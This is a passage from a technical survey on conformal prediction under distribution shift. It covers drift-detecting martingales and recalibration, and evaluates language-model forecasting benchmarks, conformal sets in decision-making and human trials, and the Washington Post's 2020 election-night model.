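| New miss rate (%) | Forecasts until the alarm | Misses in that time | Misses beyond the permitted 10% |
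|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,425 | 171 | 28 |
| 15 | 245 | 37 | 12 |
| 20 | 68 | 14 | 7 |
| 41 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Mild failures do more total damage before the alarm than severe ones because they take much longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay falls as the increase in risk grows. In practice r is unknown, so a real monitor will be slower than this.

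Detection will be slower still if outcomes are scarce. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the missing outcomes. They compute the average loss using these predictions, then correct it by the average difference between the losses computed with predicted and true outcomes in the few cases where the true outcome is known. The correction removes the bias however inaccurate the predictions are, but more accurate ones give tighter bounds.

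They tested this on a small language model that answered 16 questions per time step, only one of which had a true label. From step 200 they added questions that were too hard for the model. Its average error rate since the start crossed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, after the model had answered some 3,500 more questions. The alarm came at step 530 when the monitor used only the true labels, and at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model. The default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delay.

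### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the other starts weighting past scores by estimated likelihood ratios, as in conformal prediction under covariate shift. The weighted p-value is the total weight of the scores larger than the new one, with ties split at random. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the estimated ratios are right, the weighted martingale should not grow.

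Comparing the two martingales gives a rough diagnosis. If only the input martingale rises, the weights have corrected for the shift. If both rise, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for weighting to work. If only the weighted martingale rises, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. In a test on medical spending data, the researchers shifted the inputs after 500 test cases in a way that did not reduce coverage. An ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one raised none and its intervals became narrower.

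They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and compared their method with the miss tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average delay for weighted intervals, counted in forecasts. The strict setting limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the relaxed setting allows one false alarm every 20,000 forecasts on average.

| Data | Strict: martingale | Strict: misses | Relaxed: martingale | Relaxed: misses |
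|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were more than three times as fast as miss tracking in the strict setting, but most of that advantage disappeared in the relaxed one. Miss tracking is slower partly because it needs extra held-out data to bound the old miss rate. It also doesn't account for the size of each error, because it measures the miss rate, which is what the user cares about.

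The main theorem in the first four versions of *WATCH* was wrong. The researchers found the gap through a review of the theory with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the fifth version adds the condition that, given the values of the past cases, the next case must not depend on their order. This condition holds for the covariate shift they tested but usually fails for a time series, where yesterday's value predicts today's better than last month's values do.

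Forecast monitors in general have this weakness. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that dependence among forecast errors can carry over to a monitor's scores, and that overlapping forecasts and models that adapt as they run can make it worse. A heat wave could then win the gambler a lot of money even without lasting drift. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in shuffled batches. Shuffling each week's errors hides their order within the week, but a whole week of large errors would still stand out.

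### Systems that choose their own data

Some systems cause the shift themselves. A program that designs proteins uses the results so far to choose the next protein to test, and it favours those it predicts will do well. The new input therefore differs from the old ones and also depends on them.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that suitable weights exist even here. Take the bag of n + 1 cases again, and let f be the joint probability density of the whole sequence. The weight of case i is the probability that it came last, given what is in the bag:

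weight of i = (sum of f over all orders that end with i) / (sum of f over all orders).

The quantile with these weights gives at least 1 − α coverage for any sequence that has a density, regardless of how it drifts or how its cases depend on one another. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density, so each weight is 1/(n + 1).

The result mostly shows what is possible in principle. Twenty cases can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Worse, the user would have to know f, and people use conformal prediction because they don't know it.

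The sums become manageable when most of f cancels. Suppose the first n inputs were random draws from a known distribution p₀, the system chose the next one, and the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same throughout. That relation contributes the same factor to every order and drops out. What remains is

weight of i ∝ (probability that the system would choose xᵢ after seeing the other n cases) / p₀(xᵢ).

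The user can compute the numerator, because it describes the user's own system, but must refit the model once for each case. If the system has made several choices in a row, their order matters too. With 100 initial cases, there are 101 ways to fill the last place after one choice, 10,302 ways to fill the last two after two, and about a million ways to fill the last three after three.

In simulated protein design and active learning, where a model picks the cases to be labelled, the weighted sets kept their coverage when existing methods lost it. But if a system strongly favours its latest choice, that case gets most of the weight. Once that case's share exceeds α, the interval is infinite, so the system has to keep some randomness in its choices for the intervals to be usable.

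None of this covers a forecast that changes the outcome. If the operator publishes a warning of high demand and households respond by using less power, the relation between inputs and demand changes and no longer cancels out.

### After an alarm

The operator can widen the intervals the same day, without waiting for new outcomes. This requires only a judgement about how bad the shift might be, which the worst-case methods described earlier convert into an interval width.

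Recalibration keeps the model but recomputes the intervals from its errors on new data. It needs outcomes from after the change, preferably a few hundred. (If only the inputs have changed and they overlap with the old ones, likelihood-ratio weights can recalibrate the intervals without new outcomes.) Old scores are a poor substitute for new ones. When *Certified Adaptive Refresh* replaced a language model with a smaller one, with a target miss rate of 10%, the actual rate was 8.9% after calibration on fresh data and 15.4% with the old model's scores.

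Recalibration restores average coverage, but it may leave the intervals too narrow where the old model now fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of the new sample to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old classifier will be right. This is easier than retraining the classifier. Suppose a fraud detector gives a transaction a 97% chance of being legitimate, but the audit model gives the detector only a 60% chance of being right. The method changes the probabilities to 60% legitimate and 40% fraudulent, then calibrates on the rest of the new sample, so the prediction set is more likely to include both labels.

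A variant sorts cases by the audit model's output and calibrates for overlapping groups, such as those above and below 50%, 70% and 90%. If the audit model puts 2% of all cases on the wrong side of a threshold, a group that makes up a fifth of the population can lose up to 11 points of coverage at a 90% target. Average coverage is still guaranteed even if the audit model is useless, but only while future cases are exchangeable with the new sample, so the guarantee no longer applies if the fraudsters change tactics again.

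Retraining needs more data than recalibration, and separate cases to calibrate the new model. The operator also has to decide how far back the training data should go. Vovk and colleagues propose running a martingale backwards from the latest case and stopping where it detects a break. To avoid retraining because of a false alarm, they split the training data into three parts, run a martingale for each, and retrain only when two of the three raise an alarm.

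The remaining option is to abstain, which requires a fallback. The operator might return to a large fixed reserve, or let a human planner decide on days when an audit model predicts that the forecast will fail. The forecasting model should still run in the background, because the operator needs its errors to recalibrate the intervals and to tell when it is safe to use them again.

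## Do these methods suit language models that forecast events?

The grid operator forecasts the same quantity every day and learns the answer the next evening. Language models now forecast elections, conflicts and economic figures, where each question is new. For example, one question might be whether the central bank will raise interest rates in September, and another whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. The forecast is usually the probability that the answer is "yes". The more elaborate systems search the web for news, put the question to several models and combine their answers.

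### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers mostly grade such forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

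Calibration is only part of a good Brier score. The forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in the town where it rains on 30% of days, scores 0.21. Suppose another forecaster there announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and both figures match the observed frequencies. That forecaster is no better calibrated but scores 0.09. The improvement comes from resolution, the extent to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A standard decomposition is

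Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

where uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In the town it is 0.21, and the better forecaster has a resolution of 0.12.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six older models, without web search, 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, so the models added little.

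Systems built for forecasting now roughly match the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the October scores as 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.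 Both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. A head-to-head score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate. The bots scored −20.03 over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

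The Metaculus comparison is the cleaner of the two because the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, one superforecaster objects that with enough AI entries, some will eventually pass the human mark by luck. On questions taken from prediction markets, entrants also receive the market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had beaten that price after a correction for the number of tests.

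Other studies also find that language models are less accurate than existing forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.095 for the best model alone and 0.076 for a recalibrated external forecast on 4,974 questions. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073, so the models contributed some information that the external forecast lacked.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models on 144 market questions from September 2026, giving each model the same stored search results. The models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, against 0.176 for the market price. Their average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had only about half its resolution. The models mainly lacked information, which no conformal method can supply, though they were general models rather than the specialised systems that lead ForecastBench.

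### Yes, no, both or neither

A conformal set for a yes-or-no question can contain yes, no, both or neither. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has answered 1,000 past questions. It gave the likelier answer a probability of 95% on 600 of them and 70% on the other 400. If the nonconformity score is the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, then 570 scores are 0.05, 280 are 0.30, 120 are 0.70 and 30 are 0.95.

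For a 90% target, q is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.70, so the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For an 80% target, q is 0.30, so an answer needs a probability of at least 70% to be included.

| Model's probability of "yes" | Set at a 90% target | Set at an 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | yes | yes |
| 70% | yes and no | yes |
| 60% | yes and no | neither |
| 30% | yes and no | no |
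| 5% | no | no |

At the 80% target, forecasts of 95% and 70% produce the same set, although "yes" is wrong 5% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The coverage guarantee holds, but replacing the probabilities with sets loses information.

The loss matters for decisions. Suppose a relief agency moves supplies to a region whenever the chance of fighting exceeds 20%. The agency would act on a 30% forecast, but the set for that forecast is either "yes and no", which gives no guidance, or "no", which suggests doing nothing.

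A better model does not solve this problem. If every question is a fair coin toss, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, but a 90% set still has to contain both answers at least 80% of the time, as Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification*. Sets are more useful for questions with many possible answers, such as a leadership contest with twelve candidates, where a set of three names rules out the other nine.

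### Questions with numerical answers

Conformal intervals apply directly when the answer is a number, and language models need them because their own intervals contain the answer less often than they should. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models by asking for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of earlier news. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, covered 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

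The quantile-based score of Romano and colleagues can widen such intervals. Because the answers to different questions range from fractions to millions, it makes sense to compute the scores on logarithms. One question was about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Suppose a model had given an interval of 130 to 180 million ounces. If past questions give q = 0.2, the method divides the lower end by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and multiplies the upper end by the same factor. The interval becomes 106 to 220 million ounces, which contains the answer.

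This corrects average coverage but may leave large differences between questions. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A single q would make the intervals too wide for small quantities and too narrow for large ones. The user doesn't know the true answers in advance, but could calibrate separately by the size of the model's estimate. Grouping questions by the number of searches might also help, since coverage fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times.

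*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) proposes the same kind of conformal correction for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that someone could look up. Those quantities don't change between calibration and use, so they can't be used to test how well the correction works under drift. There seems to be no published test of conformal intervals on language models' forecasts of real events. Such a test would be useful because these models may be strongest on numerical questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no ones, though there were only 21 continuous numerical questions.

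### Why past questions are a poor guide

A forecaster needs resolved questions to calibrate on, and there are several reasons why they may not be exchangeable with the next one.

The topics of forecasting questions change over time. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on questions about geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. If last year's questions were mostly about sports and this year's are mostly about wars, last year's errors have the wrong distribution for this year's forecasts. Weights can correct for a new mix of topics if the distribution of errors within each topic stays the same.

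The choice of questions also affects the errors. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which removed most of the easy questions. A model calibrated on their questions would look too cautious on a typical set that includes near-certainties. Errors on questions about the same election also tend to be correlated, like errors from the same heat wave.

When developers update a model, its errors on one topic can change without much effect on its average score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitical questions and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same questions, though their overall scores differed by only 0.009. With only 34 questions, some of the difference on that topic may be luck. In *ForecastGym*, changing the search engine also moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models.

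Slow resolution distorts the record in a less obvious way. The question "Will the minister resign by 31 December?" can resolve as "yes" on any day but as "no" only at the deadline. In October, all the resolved questions of this type with that deadline therefore have the answer "yes", and recalibrating on them would push every probability up. The user can avoid this by waiting for each question's deadline before using its answer, but the data will then be older.

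Rerunning a new model on old questions avoids the wait, but the answers may be in its training data or turn up in a search. Tao and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 settled questions, with filters meant to exclude pages published after the original forecast date. With one search provider, the filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an error score of 0.080 using those results, compared with 0.224 using results saved before the outcomes. Calibrating on such artificially low errors would produce intervals far too narrow for real forecasts.

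Recall of memorized answers is harder to detect when a model forecasts without search. Li and colleagues found no sharp drop in accuracy on questions that resolved after their dividing date. However, three of the four Claude models have training cutoffs later than that date, so their training data may include some of the "new" questions too. Opus 4.1 has an earlier cutoff, and it scored slightly worse on the old questions than on the new ones, which does not suggest memorization.

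### Recalibrating the probabilities

For yes-or-no questions, a user can correct the model's probabilities. In *ForecastGym*, events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability near 5% happened 38% of the time, so a user might replace 5% with 38%. Histogram binning does this for every range of forecasts by sorting past forecasts into bins by probability and replacing each new forecast with the frequency of "yes" in its bin.

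Gupta and colleagues prove that when the questions are independent draws from one distribution, the new probability from binning is, with high confidence, within a known margin of the true frequency for its bin. For a bin fixed in advance and 90% confidence, a standard inequality gives a margin of 8.7 percentage points if the bin holds 200 past questions and 27 points if it holds 20. A tournament with 99 questions split into five bins averages about 20 per bin, which is too few to give much assurance.

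Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes, can work with less data. But Gupta and colleagues prove that it cannot have this kind of guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. It can give every question a slightly different probability, so no single value recurs often enough to be checked.

Recalibration reduces calibration error but doesn't add resolution. The average forecast in *ForecastGym* was already as well calibrated as the market, so recalibrating it would have done little to close the gap.

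### Two probabilities instead of one

Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced Venn–Abers predictors in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012). The method gives an exact calibration guarantee for a finite number of past questions, but it returns two probabilities instead of one.

1. Add the new question to the resolved ones as though its answer were "no". Fit a curve from the model's probabilities to the observed outcomes, with the sole restriction that it never goes down (isotonic regression). The curve's value at the new question is p₀.
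2. Do the same as though the answer were "yes". The value is now p₁.

Suppose the curve both times groups the new question with the same 19 past questions, 14 of which were answered "yes". Then p₀ = 14/20, or 70%, and p₁ = 15/20, or 75%. With only four past questions in the group, three of them answered "yes", p₀ would be 60% and p₁ would be 80%. A user can therefore tell from a wide gap that there are few comparable cases.

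If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that matches the eventual answer is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) notes that nobody knows which of the two probabilities this is until the question resolves. A user who needs one number can take p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 71.4% for the group of 19, but this merged number isn't guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated.

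*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates the guarantee when it describes the range from p₀ to p₁ as certain to contain the true probability. Suppose half the events in a group were certain to happen and the other half were certain not to. The range would be close to 50%, which is the right frequency for the group but not the true probability of any event in it.

### A probability for every threshold

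Many yes-or-no questions are about whether a number will pass a threshold, and a conformal predictive system can give probabilities for every threshold at once. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 3.0% and has 99 past errors, 79 of which would put the outcome at or below 3.4%. The new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the method gives a probability between 79/100 and 80/100 that inflation will be at most 3.4%. Repeating this for every threshold produces lower and upper probability curves.

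If the cases are exchangeable, a calibrated probability distribution lies between the two curves. Outcomes fall below its 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. These frequencies are averages over all cases, like marginal coverage. Versions based on bins satisfy a stronger condition. Among cases with the same forecast distribution, the probability for each threshold matches the observed frequency.

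Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) extend these guarantees to non-exchangeable data in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*. They use the same kind of weights that Prinster and colleagues used for prediction sets, and the guarantees hold under any shift if the weights are correct. They also use these weights to extend Venn–Abers predictors to shifted data, apparently for the first time.

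Because users usually have to estimate the weights, Jonkers and Ziegel also widen the curves to allow for errors in the estimates. If the estimated weights in the inflation example are all equal but each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the range widens from 79–80% to 63–90%. That might be acceptable for a change in the mix of topics, which a user can measure, but nobody knows how wide the limits on the weights should be for an unprecedented crisis.

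### Calibration on any sequence

Online calibration aims for forecasts that match observed frequencies in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the answers, so it does not require past questions to resemble future ones. An adversary who knows each forecast in advance can make any fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated by answering "yes" whenever the forecast is below 50% and "no" otherwise.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can overcome this by randomizing, as long as the adversary has to choose the answer before seeing the random draw. A simple later version uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and tracks how often events happened when each value was forecast. If a value's record is accurate, the method forecasts that value. Otherwise, some value that has been too low must sit just below one that has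 been too high, because 0% can't have been too high and 100% can't have been too low. The method picks one of these two at random, with chances that make the expected errors cancel. In the long run, the forecasts are calibrated to within about the grid spacing.

Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005, avoids randomness by imagining a gambler who bets against the forecasts. For each possible forecast p, the gambler announces a stake s(p), positive for a bet on "yes" and negative for a bet on "no", and wins s(p)(o − p), where o is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The stake has to change continuously with p. The forecaster chooses a p where the stake is zero. If there is none, the forecaster chooses 100% when the stake is positive everywhere and 0% when it is negative everywhere. The gambler therefore never makes money, whatever the answers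 turn out to be. If the gambler's strategy would profit from poor calibration, the forecasts have to be well calibrated in the long run. The adversary's trick fails because a continuous strategy can't treat 49.9% and 50.1% very differently, and for the same reason the guarantee covers neighbouring forecasts together.

Long-run calibration is no evidence of skill, because neither method has to use the content of the questions. For example, if the answers alternate between "yes" and "no", forecasting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who noticed the pattern would get a perfect score of 0.

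Defensive forecasting can do better if the gambler's stakes also depend on the topic and on a language model's own probability. The forecasts then have to be calibrated for, say, elections in which the model gives the incumbent about an 80% chance. The guarantee is of little use for each such condition until many questions that meet it have resolved, which may take years for national elections.

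## When is a coverage guarantee a reason to trust a forecast?

Coverage, like long-run calibration, describes a procedure over many cases, but users usually have one case in front of them. Suppose a diagnostic model with 95% coverage gives a doctor the set {B, D} for a patient. The guarantee doesn't support the natural reading, given in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". If 80% of patients get a set with one disease, and those sets are right 98% of the time, then sets with two diseases, like this doctor's, can be right only 83% of the time and overall coverage is still 95%.

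The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on a set that is too small.

### Many decisions or one

Someone who makes the same decision repeatedly may need to know only the average number of misses. The grid operator expects about 36.5 a year from 90% intervals. If each miss costs $10,000 in emergency power, whichever day it falls on, the operator can budget $365,000 a year and compare that with the price of a larger reserve.

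It does matter if misses are most common when they are most expensive. In the earlier example, one day in ten is stormy, and coverage is 90% overall but only 50% on stormy days. If a miss on a stormy day costs $100,000, the annual cost is about $2.0 million, compared with about $0.7 million if coverage were 90% on both kinds of day.

Coverage is more useful to the hospital, which treats thousands of patients, than to any one of them. A patient who decides only once whether to have an operation can't average out the misses over a year. A calibrated probability would be more useful to this patient. It also describes a group, but only the patients with the same forecast rather than all patients, and it shows how likely each disease is, which the set {B, D} does not.

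### The user for whom a set is enough

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify a kind of user who loses nothing by receiving a prediction set. They start from a known result. If a forecast's probabilities are calibrated, a user who wants the highest average utility and has only the forecast to go on can do no better than to treat it as true and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

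Their own user is risk-averse and wants a floor under the result. For each case x, this user chooses an action a(x) and a floor ν(x) such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility of an action given the outcome. The aim is to make the floor as high as possible on average. In finance, such a floor is called value at risk.

If the user knows only the prediction set and its coverage, and α is below 0.5, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is highest. No other rule guarantees a better result under the worst-case distribution consistent with that coverage.

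Even a user who knows the whole distribution can't do better than this rule applied to a well-chosen set. For each case, that set contains every outcome for which the best possible policy's action reaches the floor. It includes the true outcome whenever the floor holds, so it has the required coverage, and the action's worst result within the set is no lower than the floor.

Consider a relief agency that can either wait or move supplies to a region. The (invented) utilities are as follows.

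| Action | Peace | Clashes | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Move supplies | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In the first region, the probabilities are 70% for peace, 22% for clashes and 8% for war. The smallest set with at least 90% coverage is {peace, clashes}. Within that set, the worst result is 6 for waiting and 5 for moving, so the agency waits. Waiting also has the higher expected utility, 8.3 against 5.7. With a 95% target, the set has to include war. The worst result is then 0 for waiting and 5 for moving, so the agency moves.

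In the second region, the probabilities are 9% for peace, 83% for clashes and 8% for war. The smallest 90% set is again {peace, clashes}, so the agency would wait. But moving now has the higher expected utility, 6.9 against 5.9. It is also better for the risk-averse user, because the set {clashes, war} has 91% coverage and guarantees a utility of 7. Because the smallest set can be the wrong one for a decision, as it is here, Kiyani and colleagues propose risk-averse calibration, a conformal method that uses the utilities to build the sets.

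This kind of risk aversion does not account for how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. If waiting through a war had a utility of −1,000, the expected utility of waiting in the first region would be about −72. But the 90% set and its floor would not change, so the agency would still wait.

The floor is also guaranteed only on average over cases. Suppose a third of regions are like the first one and the rest are certain to stay at peace. Using the set {peace} everywhere gives the highest average floor, which is 10. That floor holds in 90% of all cases but in only 70% of the regions at risk. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees for groups that the user specifies.

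They tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it meant taking no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Risk-averse calibration with α = 0.02 reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. With their utilities, taking no action maximizes expected utility only if the probability of healthy lungs is above one half, so the classifier must have been badly wrong about most of these patients. The result is good evidence that a cautious rule limits the damage from a poor model, but it is not evidence about drift, because they split the images at random. Their guarantee also requires exchangeable data.

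Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, are more sceptical about sets as an aid to decisions. They object that coverage does not describe the case at hand, and that a risk-neutral user has no well-defined best way to use a set. The two regions illustrate the second objection, because the right response to the same set is to wait in one and move in the other. Kiyani and colleagues' theorem does not answer this objection, because it covers only users who want a floor on their payoff. Despite their difference in tone, the two papers agree that calibrated probabilities suit risk-neutral users and that sets suit a particular kind of risk-averse user.

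There seems to be no direct reply to the critique, but *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the set for a different purpose. A person proposes a set of answers and the AI revises it. One guarantee limits how often the AI removes a correct answer the person included (counterfactual harm). Another limits how often it fails to add a correct answer the person missed (complementarity). Both guarantees still hold only on average, but they are about whether the AI helps the person.

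### Do sets help people?

How people use conformal sets in practice is an empirical question. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the sets' coverage to that of the three-label lists. The effect sizes in the table are differences in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between people.

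| Task | Coverage of sets (%) | Average set size | Effect against no help | Effect against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Sets did not consistently make people faster. On emotions and names, sets improved people's decisions, but people with sets were still less accurate than the model's top answer alone. People did worse with sets than without help on some kinds of object that the model recognized poorly.

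The benefit came largely from small sets. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, Cresswell and colleagues raised the average set size for emotions from 2.49 to 2.77 while keeping the same coverage target, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They never showed anyone the model's probabilities, so we can't tell from the trial whether sets are better than probabilities.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did show probabilities. They recruited 600 people, who each labelled 16 images by choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, another saw the model's top label with its probability, a third saw the top ten labels with their probabilities, and a fourth saw a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Twelve of each person's images were blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost,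 unlike anything in the calibration set. The table gives estimated accuracy in percent for some of the image types.

| Images | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, smaller sets | – | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 | 8 |
| Corrupted, easy | – | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 17 |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 | 30 |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 | 91 |

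Sets were worse than probabilities on easy images and better on hard corrupted ones. A list of 91 labels may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but in the last row, people with sets were no better at naming the image than people without help, and those with the top ten labels did much worse.

The study tested drift in the inputs but not what happens when coverage fails, because the sets grew enough to still contain the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted images. The top-ten lists contained it for 60% of the hard corrupted images with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger sets. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing sets whose coverage has failed. Such sets would probably cause problems, because 48% of the people with sets chose all their labels for corrupted images from them. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people also chose from the set about as often as its stated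 coverage warranted. If actual coverage fell to 60% while the screen still showed 94%, people who relied on the sets that much would often be misled.

Later experiments have looked at other ways of presenting uncertainty. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), crowd workers reached the right answer more often when the AI had a stricter complementarity guarantee. The workers' own sets always had three answers, so larger sets can't explain the gain. Cabitza, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, reports a study of 184 people solving logic puzzles with an AI adviser. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, and miscalibrated ones by only 2. This result is more relevant to drift, because a shift in the data can make well-calibrated scores miscalibrated. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*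 (2025) found that hiding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from clinicians' over-reliance on an AI but made them miss more diagnoses.

### Conformal intervals on election night

During the 2020 US election, The Washington Post published conformal intervals from a live model that estimated how the uncounted votes would split. The model was meant to give readers a sense of where the count was heading. Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) quotes Jeremy Bowers, the Post's director of engineering, as saying that the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes".

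An earlier version by Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020) estimated each precinct's turnout from past elections, then updated the estimates for outstanding precincts as others reported. The Washington Post's *Election-Night Model* describes how Lenny Bronner of the Post and John Cherian, a Stanford statistician, used quantile regression with a conformal correction for the general election. The model compared each county's result with the previous election and related the change to the county's demographics. Readers saw the range of likely outcomes as a bar with graded shading, according to Stanford News (2021). Joe Biden's range was lopsided on election night, which is possible because quantile regression fits the two ends separately. The Post later explained the method with an invented state called Voteland, according to FlowingData's *Election modeling explained* (2022).

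Counties do not report in random order. The first results usually come from small communities where more people vote in person, and they rarely resemble the final outcome. Cherian and Bronner therefore had to assume that changes since 2016 in the counties that had reported would also appear in demographically similar counties that had not. This assumption may fail, as it did in Barber and colleagues' test on the same election, where weighting counties by similarity still left coverage below target.

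The order in which a county counts its votes matters too. *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021) studies the tendency of votes counted after election night to favour Democrats. The margin in a county with 80% of its votes counted may therefore be misleading, even if the model is accurate for every county that has finished counting.

Readers also care about states more than counties, and coverage for counties doesn't guarantee coverage for states. Suppose a state has 100 equally large counties, each with a 90% interval of 4 percentage points on either side of the forecast. The state's 90% interval should extend 0.4 points on either side if the county errors are normal and independent, but 4 points if every county has the same error. The 2020 model combined the county intervals by assuming a normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair of counties, which is the kind of assumption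 that conformal prediction is supposed to avoid.

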